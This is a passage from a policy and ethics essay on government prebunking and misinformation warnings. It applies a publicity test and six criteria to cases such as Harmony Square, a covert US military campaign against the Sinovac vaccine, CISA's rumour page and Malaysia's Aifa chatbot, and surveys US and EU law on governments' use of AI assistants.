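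The test easily separates the ministry's two messages. The ministry could announce that it warns people about false claims that might put them off a safe vaccine. But if it announced that it calls accurate reports misleading in advance so that people won't believe them, most people who heard this would stop trusting its warnings, and the method would no longer work.

Passing the test is not enough, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant meant it only to identify wrong principles, not to prove others right. It also points out an awkward consequence of his examples, that powerful rulers can announce more of what they do. A ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten rebels with death without making the threat less effective. Similarly, a government that controlled most of the media could announce that it was inoculating citizens against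 "unpatriotic" criticism, and the campaign might still succeed.

The test can also rule out harmless secrecy if people apply it to every detail. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. An election office might have good reason not to publish a list of hoaxes it expects, because the list could inspire people to spread them. It could publish its rule for keeping such lists secret and release each list after the election. Citizens could then debate the rule in advance and check later whether the office had followed it.

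Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, defended a much broader kind of secrecy. He thought that some acts might be right only if they stayed secret, and that the belief that secrecy can make them right should stay fairly secret too. He argued, for example, that a few careful lies might do good, but that ordinary people who heard about these exceptions might start lying more freely. A health ministry that wanted to exaggerate its certainty about a vaccine might find this argument attractive. But officials who believe they know better than the public have been wrong before, and secrecy would remove the best chance of discovering that the ministry was wrong.

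Another problem is that a government can choose how to describe its method. "We help people recognise misinformation" sounds fine, and it could describe both of the ministry's messages. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that the publicity principle, as Thaler and Sunstein use it, is far too weak to prevent the state from manipulating people illegitimately. They propose also distinguishing nudges that are transparent to the people they affect from those that are not.

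For an AI assistant, this means applying the test to the actual instructions, not just a summary of the policy. Researchers could show some users the relevant part of the system prompt and the reason for choosing the claim, then compare them with users who saw only the warning. If the warning worked only on users who didn't know why they were getting it, that would be good evidence that it depended on concealment. A warning that worked equally well in both groups could still be false or unfair.

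### Objections to inoculation itself

Inoculation deliberately makes people feel that their beliefs are under threat, and one can object to this even when the operator is honest about what it is doing. Defenders can answer that "threat" here mostly means a motive to defend a belief, and that more of it doesn't seem to produce more resistance. A feeling of threat can also be appropriate by Noggle's standard, since someone about to receive a false polling date, for example, has good reason to be on guard.

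This reply is a good one when the message accurately describes a specific danger, but a poor one when it vaguely warns of "hostile voices" and leaves people to imagine the danger. The most effective booster video that Maertens and colleagues tested left out the alarming material, so an operator has little excuse for frightening people more than the facts do.

A forewarning can also flatter people. Compton's sample wording begins by telling readers they have the right position, before they have seen any evidence. That might be harmless if the position is that people should vote on the correct day. But if the position is that a minister behaved well, it encourages readers to treat an open question as settled and to see anyone who raises it as an attacker.

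A second objection is that inoculation presents opponents' arguments in a weakened form, which risks turning them into straw men. Defenders can reply that a writer can weaken a claim without distorting it, by stating it briefly and answering it immediately. Some claims also have no stronger form, such as the claim that people can vote by text message in an election that accepts only paper ballots.

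That defence works for plain factual errors but not for serious disagreements. Suppose critics have five objections to a policy and the government's assistant presents only the weakest two. Even if it describes both accurately and refutes them honestly, users may conclude that the critics have no better arguments, because the government has hidden the three stronger ones.

A government that answers only weak objections may leave people unprepared for the strong ones, because refuting some objections does not always protect people against others. But the government could still gain if people came to distrust its critics and stopped listening to them, so a campaign's effect on belief in rumours is not enough to judge it by.

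The third and most serious objection is that prebunking may close people's minds before they have heard the other side. People may first hear a criticism in the government's words, along with reasons to dismiss it, rather than from the critics themselves, as they would in an ordinary debate. When the critics later make their case, it seems familiar and already refuted.

Defenders of prebunking can reply that somebody has to speak first, and that a falsehood also has an unfair advantage when people hear it first. Van der Linden and colleagues add that increased scepticism in some studies may come from showing participants more false items than true ones. They also note that reputable outlets sometimes sensationalise true stories, so it may be healthy to be slightly less certain about such headlines.

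These replies are partly right. A lesson can make people pause over sensational headlines from any source without closing their minds. But the argument for healthy scepticism does not justify a lesson that makes people doubt calm, accurate reports or become more sceptical only of the government's critics. The advantage of speaking first is also easier to justify when the facts are settled. When they are not, an operator can reduce the damage by linking to the critics' own statement and saying what evidence would change its view. A warning that did both would probably protect the government's position less, but it would leave people much better able to judge the criticism for themselves.

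### Six criteria

These arguments suggest six criteria for judging a prebunking message.

| Criterion | Status | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The refutation is true and claims no more certainty than the evidence supports | Necessary | Trickery |
| The sponsor says who it is and what it wants people to believe or do | Necessary | Hidden influence |
| People can decline and argue back | Necessary | Pressure |
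| The example is a fair version of the opposing argument | Matter of degree | Straw men and missing arguments |
| The lesson also applies to the sponsor | Matter of degree | One-sided suspicion |
| Belief in true claims does not fall | Matter of degree | General scepticism |

A refutation needs to be true because a false one, even if it is an honest mistake, can make people resistant to correct information. Officials who believed a false refutation have not manipulated anyone in Noggle's sense, but once they learn that it is wrong, they should withdraw it and tell the people who received it.

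A ministry has to disclose its purpose as well as its name. Readers learn almost nothing from the label "Written with AI" about why a ministry wants them to doubt a story. If the ministry's purpose is to defend its record, it should say so in the message.

The right to decline means that people can close the message or change the subject without losing access to a service. It does not require prior consent, which would rule out every emergency warning. People should also be able to dispute the message. An assistant can answer objections directly, but the sponsor of a poster or video would need to provide a public place to challenge its claims.

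Fairness is a matter of degree because every short message leaves something out, but attributing to critics an argument they never made is false, so it fails the first criterion. A good check is to show the example to someone who holds the opposing view and ask whether they recognise it as their argument. The more reasonable the disagreement, the closer the example should come to the best version of the other side's case.

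Whether the lesson also applies to the sponsor matters most for technique-based prebunking. A lesson on misleading graphs should help people spot a misleading government graph, and including one in the examples would make this clear. A short factual warning may have no wider lesson. But the sponsor should still review its warnings together, because a long series of accurate and fair messages can protect only one side.

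The last criterion is a matter of degree, partly because no trial can prove that belief in true claims hasn't fallen at all, only that any fall is probably smaller than some amount. A slight fall might also be justified to keep people from drinking poison. It would be much harder to excuse if it mainly affected true claims that embarrassed the sponsor. In that case the campaign should stop, even if average discernment had improved.

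### Four cases

Suppose someone asks a health ministry's assistant how to tell when a post is meant to frighten them. The assistant explains how fear appeals work, gives examples and offers a short practice exercise. This is close to an ideal boost because the user has chosen the lesson, knows who is providing it and can stop at any time.

The main risk is that if all the examples come from opponents of vaccination, the user may learn to associate fear with those people rather than to examine frightening messages. The assistant should include an official message that used fear badly and a frightening message that was true. It should also tell the user when they have rejected a true item. With these changes, the lesson easily meets the criteria, though researchers would still need to test whether it lowers belief in true claims.

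Suppose an electoral commission learns that people are receiving messages telling them to vote on Friday, when the election is on Thursday. It sends every voter a warning with the correct date and a link to the official notice. This is clearly legitimate, even though nobody asked for the warning and it teaches only a single fact, so it hardly counts as a boost.

The commission knows the answer, voters can check it, and the warning leaves out no serious opposing argument. Some alarm is appropriate because people could lose their vote. The commission could also explain exactly what it was doing without making the warning less effective. If it sent the warning only to areas that usually support the government, each copy would still be true, but the commission could not defend its choice of recipients to the voters it left out.

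**A warning against a contested criticism of policy.** A government plans to cap rents, and some economists predict that landlords will respond by offering fewer homes. The housing ministry's assistant warns users that they may soon hear this "misleading claim" from people who profit from high rents. The message fails the first criterion because it presents a disputed prediction as a known falsehood. It also gives users a reason to distrust the economists instead of an answer to their argument.

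The warning would still be unacceptable if the ministry's forecast later turned out to be right, because the ministry did not know that when it sent the warning, and users had a right to hear that the question was open. The ministry could instead tell users that critics expect fewer homes, link to the critics' strongest analysis and explain why it disagrees. That would be open advocacy, which is a normal part of politics. The ministry could also prebunk a clear factual error, such as a claim that the cap applies to owner-occupied homes.

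A mother tells a public health chatbot that she lies awake worrying about her son's asthma. When she later asks about school lunches, the chatbot mentions that flu can be dangerous for children with asthma and warns her about a rumour that the flu vaccine doesn't work. If everything it says is true, whether this is manipulation depends on why it brought up the asthma.

Flu is a greater risk for many children with asthma, so the child's diagnosis is a good reason to mention it, but the parent's anxiety is not. The operator can tell which one the assistant is responding to by checking what it tells a calm parent whose child has the same condition. The assistant is responding to the child's medical needs if both parents get the same information, and exploiting fear if only the anxious parent gets the frightening version.

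The assistant would also struggle to pass the publicity test, because it would have to tell her, "I am describing the danger this way because you seem easy to frighten." She might also find it hard to refuse the conversation if she needs the same assistant to book her son's appointments. Tailoring to fear therefore fails on disclosure and probably on pressure, even if every fact is correct. An operator would probably lose little by giving up such tailoring, since personal information does not make an assistant much more persuasive on average.

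## What governments have done with prebunking

The US State Department has openly funded online games that teach people to recognise manipulation. The US military has used fake social media accounts to turn people in the Philippines against a Chinese vaccine. Officials defended both as answers to foreign propaganda. Other governments have published guidance for their press officers and set up agencies to watch for foreign influence, and Malaysia's government has put a fact-checking chatbot on WhatsApp.

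### Harmony Square and Cat Park

In 2020, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, helped create the game *Harmony Square* with the Department of Homeland Security and the Dutch media group DROG. The player becomes "Chief Disinformation Officer" of a peaceful town and spends about ten minutes setting its residents against each other. The game drew on a 2019 campaign by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which used an argument about pineapple on pizza to show how foreign actors exploit divisions. Invented quarrels like these let officials teach manipulation techniques without taking sides in a real dispute.

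Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Breaking Harmony Square*, tested their own game on 681 people, 296 of whom played it while the rest played Tetris. Compared with the Tetris group, players became more likely to rate misleading posts as unreliable (by about half a standard deviation), more confident in their judgements (0.30) and less willing to share the posts (about 0.28). The researchers deliberately used only manipulative posts, 16 in all, because they wanted to teach people to spot manipulation, not to tell good content from bad. The trial therefore can't show whether players also began to distrust accurate posts. If they did, their extra confidence would have made that problem worse.

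Neither government agency helped design, analyse or write up the study. But DROG had paid Roozenbeek for his work on the game, so the study was not an outside evaluation.

The center described its role as limited to propaganda affecting "foreign audiences and elections overseas". But the game was on a free English-language website open to anyone with a browser, so this limit did little to restrict who could play. In the trial, 312 participants came from a sample recruited only in the United States.

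The center then funded *Cat Park*, a game that the Dutch studio Tilt developed with advice from the University of Cambridge. The Global Engagement Center's *Cat Park* (2022), a publicity toolkit for embassies, describes the game as intended for international players aged 15 and over, in English, Dutch, French and Russian. The toolkit's sample social media posts name the center, so people who saw them could tell that the US government was involved.

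The toolkit presents evidence less carefully. It quotes the favourable results for *Harmony Square* without mentioning that the trial included no accurate posts. *Cat Park* had its own survey before and after play, but the survey was optional and had no comparison group, so its results would be weak evidence that the game worked.

The center also advised embassies to promote *Cat Park* two to three months before important elections in their host countries. The effects of such games tend to fade without reminders, so much of any benefit could be gone by election day. The timing is also politically awkward, since American officials would probably object if a Chinese embassy promoted a game about media manipulation to American voters before an election, even if the game carried the embassy's name.

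The Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against government involvement in online speech, claims in *DHS-Funded Video Game Pits 'Superhero' Government Against 'Disinformation'* that the State Department used *Cat Park* to "inoculate" young people against populist news. The toolkit gives little support for this. In one of its images, a hot-dog vendor insists that the mayor belongs to an "ultra-secret cat-worshipping cult", which bears little resemblance to populist news. But if every accusation against an official in such a game is absurd, players practise dismissing accusations without ever having to check one that might be true.

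### Why the State Department offices closed

President Obama created the Global Engagement Center in March 2016 to counter terrorist messaging, and that December Congress extended its work to propaganda by foreign states. The center had a budget of $61 million and more than 120 staff, according to *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. It closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse. The State Department moved the work to a smaller successor office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025.

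The games were a minor part of the complaint. The center spent much of its money on grants, and critics said some of the organisations it supported were working against lawful speech by Americans. Texas and two conservative outlets, *The Daily Wire* and *The Federalist*, sued the department over technology they said could "render disfavored press outlets unprofitable". *Obama's 'Censorship' Office Goes Bankrupt* (Kaminsky, 2025) argues that the center broke its mandate to work only overseas.

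This could easily happen without anyone planning it. A tool that rates the reliability of English-language websites to counter Russian propaganda can also rate American newspapers, and advertisers can use the ratings anywhere. It is harder to say how far a government is responsible for what its grantees do with other money. The Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024) notes that some of the disputed actions were allegedly unrelated to the center's grants. Holding the center responsible for everything its partners did would rule out most organisations that study propaganda as partners, since many of them also work on domestic media. But a government that ignores its partners' other work can end up giving money and prestige to people who are trying to silence its critics.

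Rubio went much further and said the office had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". KSL noted that he gave no details of how it had done so. The department later released internal files as proof. DiResta (2026) argues in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* that the files don't support the accusation. DiResta worked at a Stanford research centre that faced similar accusations, so is not a neutral judge. Still, the department held the records and had a strong reason to publish the most damaging ones. If those documents are weak, that counts against the strongest version of the charge.

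Defenders in both parties said the center did important work against Russian and Chinese disinformation. Uren (2026), who had dealings with the center, describes it in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* as "rightly focused on countering foreign interference". A 2022 inspection by the department's own inspector general found that the center was "generally effective" in supporting other agencies' programmes, but that it depended too heavily on contractors and did not lead those agencies as the law required. These findings concern how well officials worked together and do not show whether the public became better at judging news.

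As a compromise, members of Congress proposed renewing the center until 2031 if the secretary of state certified that none of its grants would go to groups engaged in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

### Britain, Sweden and the European Union

Britain's Government Communication Service has published a guide called RESIST since 2019. It teaches press officers to recognise false information, monitor it, assess its likely impact, respond and track the results. Assessing impact is the most valuable step, because press officers who have to estimate the harm first are less likely to answer every hostile post. The most contentious step is monitoring, since officials need some idea of what people are saying to predict a rumour.

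In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published evidence that government units, including the Counter Disinformation Unit, had kept records of politicians, academics and journalists criticising pandemic policy. Ministers replied that the unit studied trends rather than individuals, and that social media companies decided for themselves what to do about posts it referred to them. The government later renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team.

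Both accounts could be accurate. Someone compiling a report on opposition to lockdowns would naturally quote the best-known opponents without intending to track them. But a member of parliament who finds their remarks in a file on disinformation is unlikely to be reassured by that, and the file could deter other people from speaking. To prebunk a claim, officials need to know what it is and roughly how fast it is spreading, but they rarely need to know who said it.

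Sweden tried to limit the risk of state persuasion through the mandate of its Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022. The agency deals with foreign influence and is not supposed to police Swedes' opinions. It ran a public campaign called "Don't be fooled" before that year's election, and it has answered a false claim that Swedish social services kidnap Muslim children. That claim was hard to fit within the mandate because both foreign accounts and parents in Sweden spread it, and some of the parents had real grievances about losing custody. The agency can explain the law on taking children into care without deciding which people repeating the claim are sincere, which is a good reason for a warning to address the claim rather than the people making it.

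Since 2015, the European Union has published EUvsDisinfo, a database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. In 2018 it withdrew entries about three Dutch media outlets after they objected. The entries were an embarrassing mistake by an official body about lawful journalism, but the outlets could see and contest them. The same verdicts would have been much harder to correct if an AI assistant had given them in private conversations. The Union's current programme, the European Democracy Shield of November 2025, includes support for a network of fact-checkers and a new centre to coordinate member states' work. The prebunking videos shown to YouTube users before the 2024 European elections came from Google and its partners.

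### Warnings about Russia and about elections

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the US government announced that Moscow was planning to fake an attack as a pretext for invading. The State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, described a film with staged explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. When a reporter asked for evidence, Price offered none beyond the government's statement that it had intelligence.

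Russia did invade, but the film never appeared. Perhaps the warning made it useless, or perhaps Russia dropped the plan for another reason or never had it. Nobody can tell which from the outcome, and no one ran a study that would help. On 18 February, Russian-backed separatist leaders announced an emergency evacuation, and journalists found from the video files that the leaders had recorded their appeals two days earlier. That was much better evidence of staging than anything Price had been able to show.

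CISA's election page, launched in October 2020 and often called "Rumor Control", set rumours about voting beside short factual answers with links to sources. It was more sensitive than a game for foreigners because it addressed domestic voters and domestic arguments, but it required less trust because its claims were narrow and easy to test. A voter who doubted an answer about postal ballots, for example, could look up the rules or ask a local election office.

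President Trump dismissed CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020, after the agency had correctly contradicted claims that the election was stolen. In February 2025, during Trump's second term, CISA paused its election security work for a review and put staff who had dealt with misinformation on leave. The AI-written articles and the chatbot that Linegar and colleagues tested in 2024 relied on CISA's answers about election security. An assistant built that way depends on staff to keep those answers up to date, and a change of government can remove those staff.

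### The hidden campaign against a Chinese vaccine

In June 2024 the Reuters journalists Chris Bing and Joel Schectman revealed that the US military had secretly campaigned against China's Sinovac vaccine during the pandemic. They identified at least 300 accounts on X, mostly posing as Filipinos. The accounts posted that the virus had also come from China and that people should trust neither China nor the vaccine. The campaign also spread the claim among Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the vaccine contained pork gelatine and was therefore forbidden.

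The campaign began as a response to Chinese propaganda. In spring 2020, Chinese officials were falsely suggesting that American soldiers had brought the virus to Wuhan, and China was winning goodwill by sending medical supplies abroad. The US government could have openly rebutted the Wuhan story with evidence, but the military wanted to damage China's standing, and Chinese masks, tests and vaccines were an obvious target. The campaign therefore shifted from refuting a falsehood to discrediting a product that many Filipinos would soon need.

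The false identities followed from that choice. Filipinos would have had good reason to discount the US military's opinion of a Chinese vaccine, so the campaign could work only if they didn't know whose opinion it was. The campaign also had the wrong measure of success, because if the aim is to make people trust China less, a person who refuses a vaccine counts as a good result. State Department officials saw the problem and objected, but the military went ahead (Satter, 2026, *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*).

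This resembled prebunking in form. The accounts began posting months before the first Sinovac doses reached the Philippines in early 2021, so people saw reasons to reject the vaccine before they were advised to take it. However, the accounts were giving deceptive warnings against sound advice.

Nobody has measured how many people stayed unvaccinated because of the campaign. Other factors, including short supplies and an earlier scare about a dengue vaccine, slowed vaccination in the Philippines. The Biden administration stopped the campaign in 2021, and the Pentagon later admitted to the Philippine government that it had made "missteps". By then it could no longer correct the messages for people who had read them.

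In March 2026 Rubio told embassies to coordinate with the military's psychological operations units to counter anti-American propaganda, and to use X's crowdsourced notes and unspecified AI tools. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, welcomes the instruction, arguing that embassies are well placed to follow what circulates locally and that psychological operations units have worked with them for decades, for example in Colombia.

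Embassies know their host countries better than an office in Washington does, but the main concern is whether the audience will know who is speaking. According to the *Guardian* report that Uren quotes, Rubio told embassies to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders to make American-funded messages "feel locally organic". A local doctor may well explain a health risk better than a diplomat, and can say who is paying. If the doctor doesn't, the audience will mistake a government's message for a neighbour's opinion. The same instruction was stricter about aid, which Harici reports had to carry "prominent, flag-forward branding".

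Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) reported in October that the department had since explained its strategy at the request of members of Congress, who were wary of what the administration might do as the midterm elections approached.

### Malaysia's fact-checking chatbot

No government appears to have used an AI assistant for prebunking, but Malaysia has come close. On 28 January 2025, its communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, launched Aifa (Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant). The country's communications regulator, the MCMC, runs it on WhatsApp and on a government fact-checking site, according to Bernama's *SEBENARNYA.MY CHATBOT AIFA LAUNCHED TO COMBAT FAKE NEWS* (2025). Users ask in Malay, English, Chinese or Tamil whether a message is true before they forward it. Aifa answers from official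 government sources, according to an opinion piece in Free Malaysia Today (2025).

This is debunking on request, since the user has already seen the claim. But the regulator could turn it into prebunking with one more instruction, such as telling the assistant to warn anyone who asks about a vaccine of two other rumours about it.

The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* (2025) reports that the fact-checker, Aifa, received 57,782 queries in about a month. An MCMC official said the aim was to shape people's thinking so that they check what they receive. That aim sounds like a boost, but the number of queries doesn't measure whether people learned to check things themselves or just to ask Aifa, or how often Aifa was right.

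Fahmi's example at the launch shows a deeper problem with relying on official sources. In The Star's *Chatbot to combat fake news* (2025), he talks about how fast fake news spreads and mentions a story that the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, was leaving his party, Umno. Tengku Zafrul left Umno at the end of May. The story may still have been false in January, but only he and a few others could have known his plans, and politicians often deny such plans until they announce them. An assistant that relies on official sources can accurately report that a minister denies a rumour, but it usually has no basis for calling the rumour false.

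The Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian press freedom group, raised this kind of concern on the day of the launch. In Free Malaysia Today's *CIJ wants 'disinformation' to be clearly defined for Aifa chatbot* (2025), its director, Wathshlah Naidu, asks for a clear definition of disinformation, regular independent audits, and an outside body to oversee the chatbot and settle disputes. She also notes that Malaysia's data protection law does not cover the government. That matters because the MCMC planned to study patterns in users' questions, according to Malaysiakini's *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy*. Those patterns would be very useful for predicting the next rumour. They would also show the MCMC, which licenses the country's largest social media platforms, what citizens doubt about their government.

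In September 2026 the regulator itself was accused of manipulating political sentiment. Anthropic reported that a Turkish firm had used its model Claude to run more than 1,000 accounts on X and to profile Malaysian constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds* (Koh, 2026) adds that Anthropic saw no sign that the operation had gained much of a following. Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) reports that the MCMC denied any part in influencing political sentiment.

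The denial may be entirely true. But a citizen who asked Aifa about the accusation would be asking the accused government's own chatbot, and an assistant limited to official sources could offer little except the denial. Aifa should at least say who runs it and link to Anthropic's report.

General public-service chatbots could do the same work, but some are not yet accurate enough to assess rumours about government announcements. Malaysia shut down a trial version of its MyGOV chatbot in August 2025 after it gave nonsensical answers. SoyaCincau (2025) found that the chatbot described the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Digital as a Filipino actor and model, and that it could not properly explain a newly announced aid payment.

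### What separates the defensible cases

| Case | Open about the sponsor | Intended audience | Could people check the claims? | Evidence on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | Yes | Foreign | Mostly techniques, with few claims to check | Trial by its creators, with manipulative posts only |
| US warning of a faked attack | Yes | Foreign and domestic | Not at the time | None |
| CISA's rumour page | Yes | Domestic | Yes | Only indirect, from trials of AI content that used CISA's facts |
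| Campaign against Sinovac | No | Foreign | Hard to check, and deceptive | None |
| Aifa | Yes | Domestic | Depends on the claim | Number of queries |

American politicians have argued mostly about whether such programmes stayed overseas. That matters because a government can use domestic messages to protect itself from its own voters, but it is a poor guide to which programmes were acceptable. The campaign against Sinovac was by far the worst of the five, and it was aimed entirely at foreigners. CISA's page, which is the easiest to defend, was written for American voters about their own elections.

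Openness is a better guide. People who knew that the State Department had paid for a game could ignore it, criticise it or ask Congress to stop funding it, and some did all three. Filipinos couldn't respond in these ways to accounts they thought belonged to their neighbours. The warning about Russia was also open, but the public still had to take it on trust. CISA's page was more defensible because it was open and also let voters check whether it was right.

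Every case in the table is weakest on outside evaluation. Linegar and colleagues came closest to providing it, but they tested their own articles and chatbot, not the government's page. None of these programmes came with a published test of whether people still believed true reports, including reports that embarrassed the government running the programme.

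## What current law allows a government to do with such a model

Suppose a housing ministry runs a chatbot that tells users it is the ministry's AI. Everything it says is accurate, but the ministry has instructed it in the system prompt to refute false criticism of the ministry and ignore false praise. This would probably be legal in the United States and the European Union. It would probably breach British guidance on government communication, though citizens could do little to enforce it. In China it would fit well with rules that require AI companies to support the state.

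Very few of the Western rules deal with which falsehoods a government chooses to correct. Most deal with other problems, such as officials who hide that a message comes from them or pressure others into silence.

### Government speech in the United States

Under the government speech doctrine, the First Amendment restricts what American governments do to other people's speech, but not what they say themselves. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a religious group wanted to put its own monument in a city park that already had a Ten Commandments monument. The Supreme Court let the city refuse, because permanent monuments in a public park express the city's own message.

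A government could hardly work if it had to fund the opposing view whenever it promoted its own. A health department that campaigned against smoking, for example, would also have to pay for the case in favour of it. The Court's answer to the danger of one-sided government persuasion is that voters can replace officials whose message they dislike.

Voters can do that only if they know who is speaking, and the doctrine doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court treated a beef advertising campaign as government speech even though many adverts credited "America's Beef Producers". The main duty to disclose who is speaking comes from budget law.

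### The ban on spending for propaganda

Since 1951, Congress has barred agencies from spending public money on propaganda it has not authorised. The fiscal year 2026 ban covers "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States", according to Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026). The ban does not define propaganda, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, has interpreted it to forbid messages that glorify an agency or its officials, purely partisan messages, and covert propaganda, in which an agency hides its role from its intended audience.

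GAO applied the test for covert propaganda in *Environmental Protection Agency* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at once, to promote a rule protecting more streams and wetlands. The EPA's message, which began "Clean water is important to me," appeared on 980 accounts in September 2014, with a potential audience of about 1.8 million. The people who signed up knew that the EPA had written it, but their friends and followers did not, so GAO ruled that it was covert propaganda.

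EPA (2016) replied that supporters could edit or reject the message and so were not mere conduits. Supporters did have that choice, but their readers still saw what looked like a friend's own opinion.

GAO cleared another part of the campaign, "Ditch the Myth". The EPA's website listed claims the agency considered false, such as that the Clean Water Act regulates groundwater, with a correction under each. Visitors could click to post the correction themselves. The graphics carried the agency's logo, and the ready-made posts ended with its account name. An agency can therefore openly refute its critics, and encourage others to spread the refutation, without breaking the ban.

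The Thunderclap ruling would matter more if an agency supplied warnings to a private company's assistant. GAO had earlier ruled against the US Medicare agency over ready-made news videos, whose source it had disclosed to television stations but not to viewers. Similarly, an AI company might know where a warning came from when its users did not, so the agency would probably have to make sure that the assistant named it as the source in the conversation.

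The ban on partisan messages is very narrow, covering only messages with no connection to official business. In *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), GAO allowed an official tweet boasting that Democrats "couldn't block the confirmation" of the agency's new deputy head, because the tweet also told the public who would help run the agency. GAO added that agencies need not give a balanced view and may rebut attacks on their policies.

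Some agencies have since gone much further. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the housing department's homepage carried a banner blaming "the radical left" (Washington Examiner, *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats*). Common Cause (2025), a campaign group, asked GAO to investigate the banner as illegal propaganda. In September 2026, a different watchdog, which enforces limits on federal employees' political activity, decided not to discipline agencies over such messages but warned them against "derogatory" ones (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*).

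The penalties for illegal spending include up to two years in prison for officials who do it knowingly and wilfully. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can only report a violation, and someone else has to act on the report.

### Messages for foreign audiences

The spending ban applies only to propaganda within the United States. GAO's *Department of Education* (2005) found that the department had broken it by paying the commentator Armstrong Williams to discuss an education law without making sure audiences knew he was paid. The ban would not prevent a US embassy from secretly paying a foreign influencer to address a foreign audience, and it would not have stopped the US military's hidden campaign against the Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines.

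The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 addresses the risk that officials will use material made for foreigners to influence Americans. For decades it kept the State Department's foreign broadcasts and publications from the domestic public. Since 2013, the law has let the department and the agency responsible for Voice of America give Americans this material on request, but they still may not use the money for these programmes to influence public opinion in the United States.

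These limits apply only to those two bodies, so they don't cover a housing or health department's chatbot. They matter more for a State Department game such as *Harmony Square*. The department can let Americans see the game but can't set out to change their opinions with it, and it is hard to tell which of the two it is doing.

### Pressure on AI companies

A government that would rather put its warnings in an assistant people already use can ask the company to include them, but it can't threaten the company. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a gun-rights group accused a New York financial regulator of threatening insurers to make them cut ties with the group. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such threats, if made, would violate the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress views they dislike.

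Victims may struggle to get a court to decide their claims. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed their claims without deciding whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, because the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and the plaintiffs had not shown that official pressure was likely to cause them further harm.

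Someone who suspected officials of changing a chatbot's answers would probably have an even harder time, because there would be no deleted post to point to and a chatbot's answers vary anyway.

### The order on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how to apply the two principles.

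The guidance covers any model an agency buys, however the agency later modifies or uses it. Agencies must consider applying the guidance to models they develop themselves, but they are not required to apply it. The guidance exempts national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

On a favourable reading, the order restrains officials. If the housing department bought a model and instructed it to defend only the department, the model would hardly be neutral. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report answers that break the principles.

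The order can also be read as giving officials more influence over models' answers, and its enforcement supports this reading. Officials decide which answers are ideological. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases to exclude. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The guidance sets no similar penalty for an agency that writes a one-sided system prompt, and it gives citizens no way to challenge the answers they receive.

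A newer contract clause gives the government more control over the chatbots its agencies buy. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, put the clause into effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final text drops an earlier ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments", though the president's order still contains such a ban. Vendors must make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may stop using a model at any time.

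Earlier in 2026, the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company argued with the Defense Department about restrictions on its use (Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). The dispute was not about political bias, but it showed that a company could lose business across the federal government by disagreeing with officials.

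The order therefore seems to extend official influence more than it restrains it. But it applies only to what the government buys, so a company could adjust the version it sells to agencies and leave its public assistant unchanged.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats public authorities much like companies when they develop or use AI, so a ministry with a chatbot must follow it. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed some of the duties it imposes. The table shows when the relevant duties apply.

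| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates for the duties on marking and high-risk systems. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the short delay for marking did not affect the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. By December 2026, only the high-risk duties had yet to take effect.

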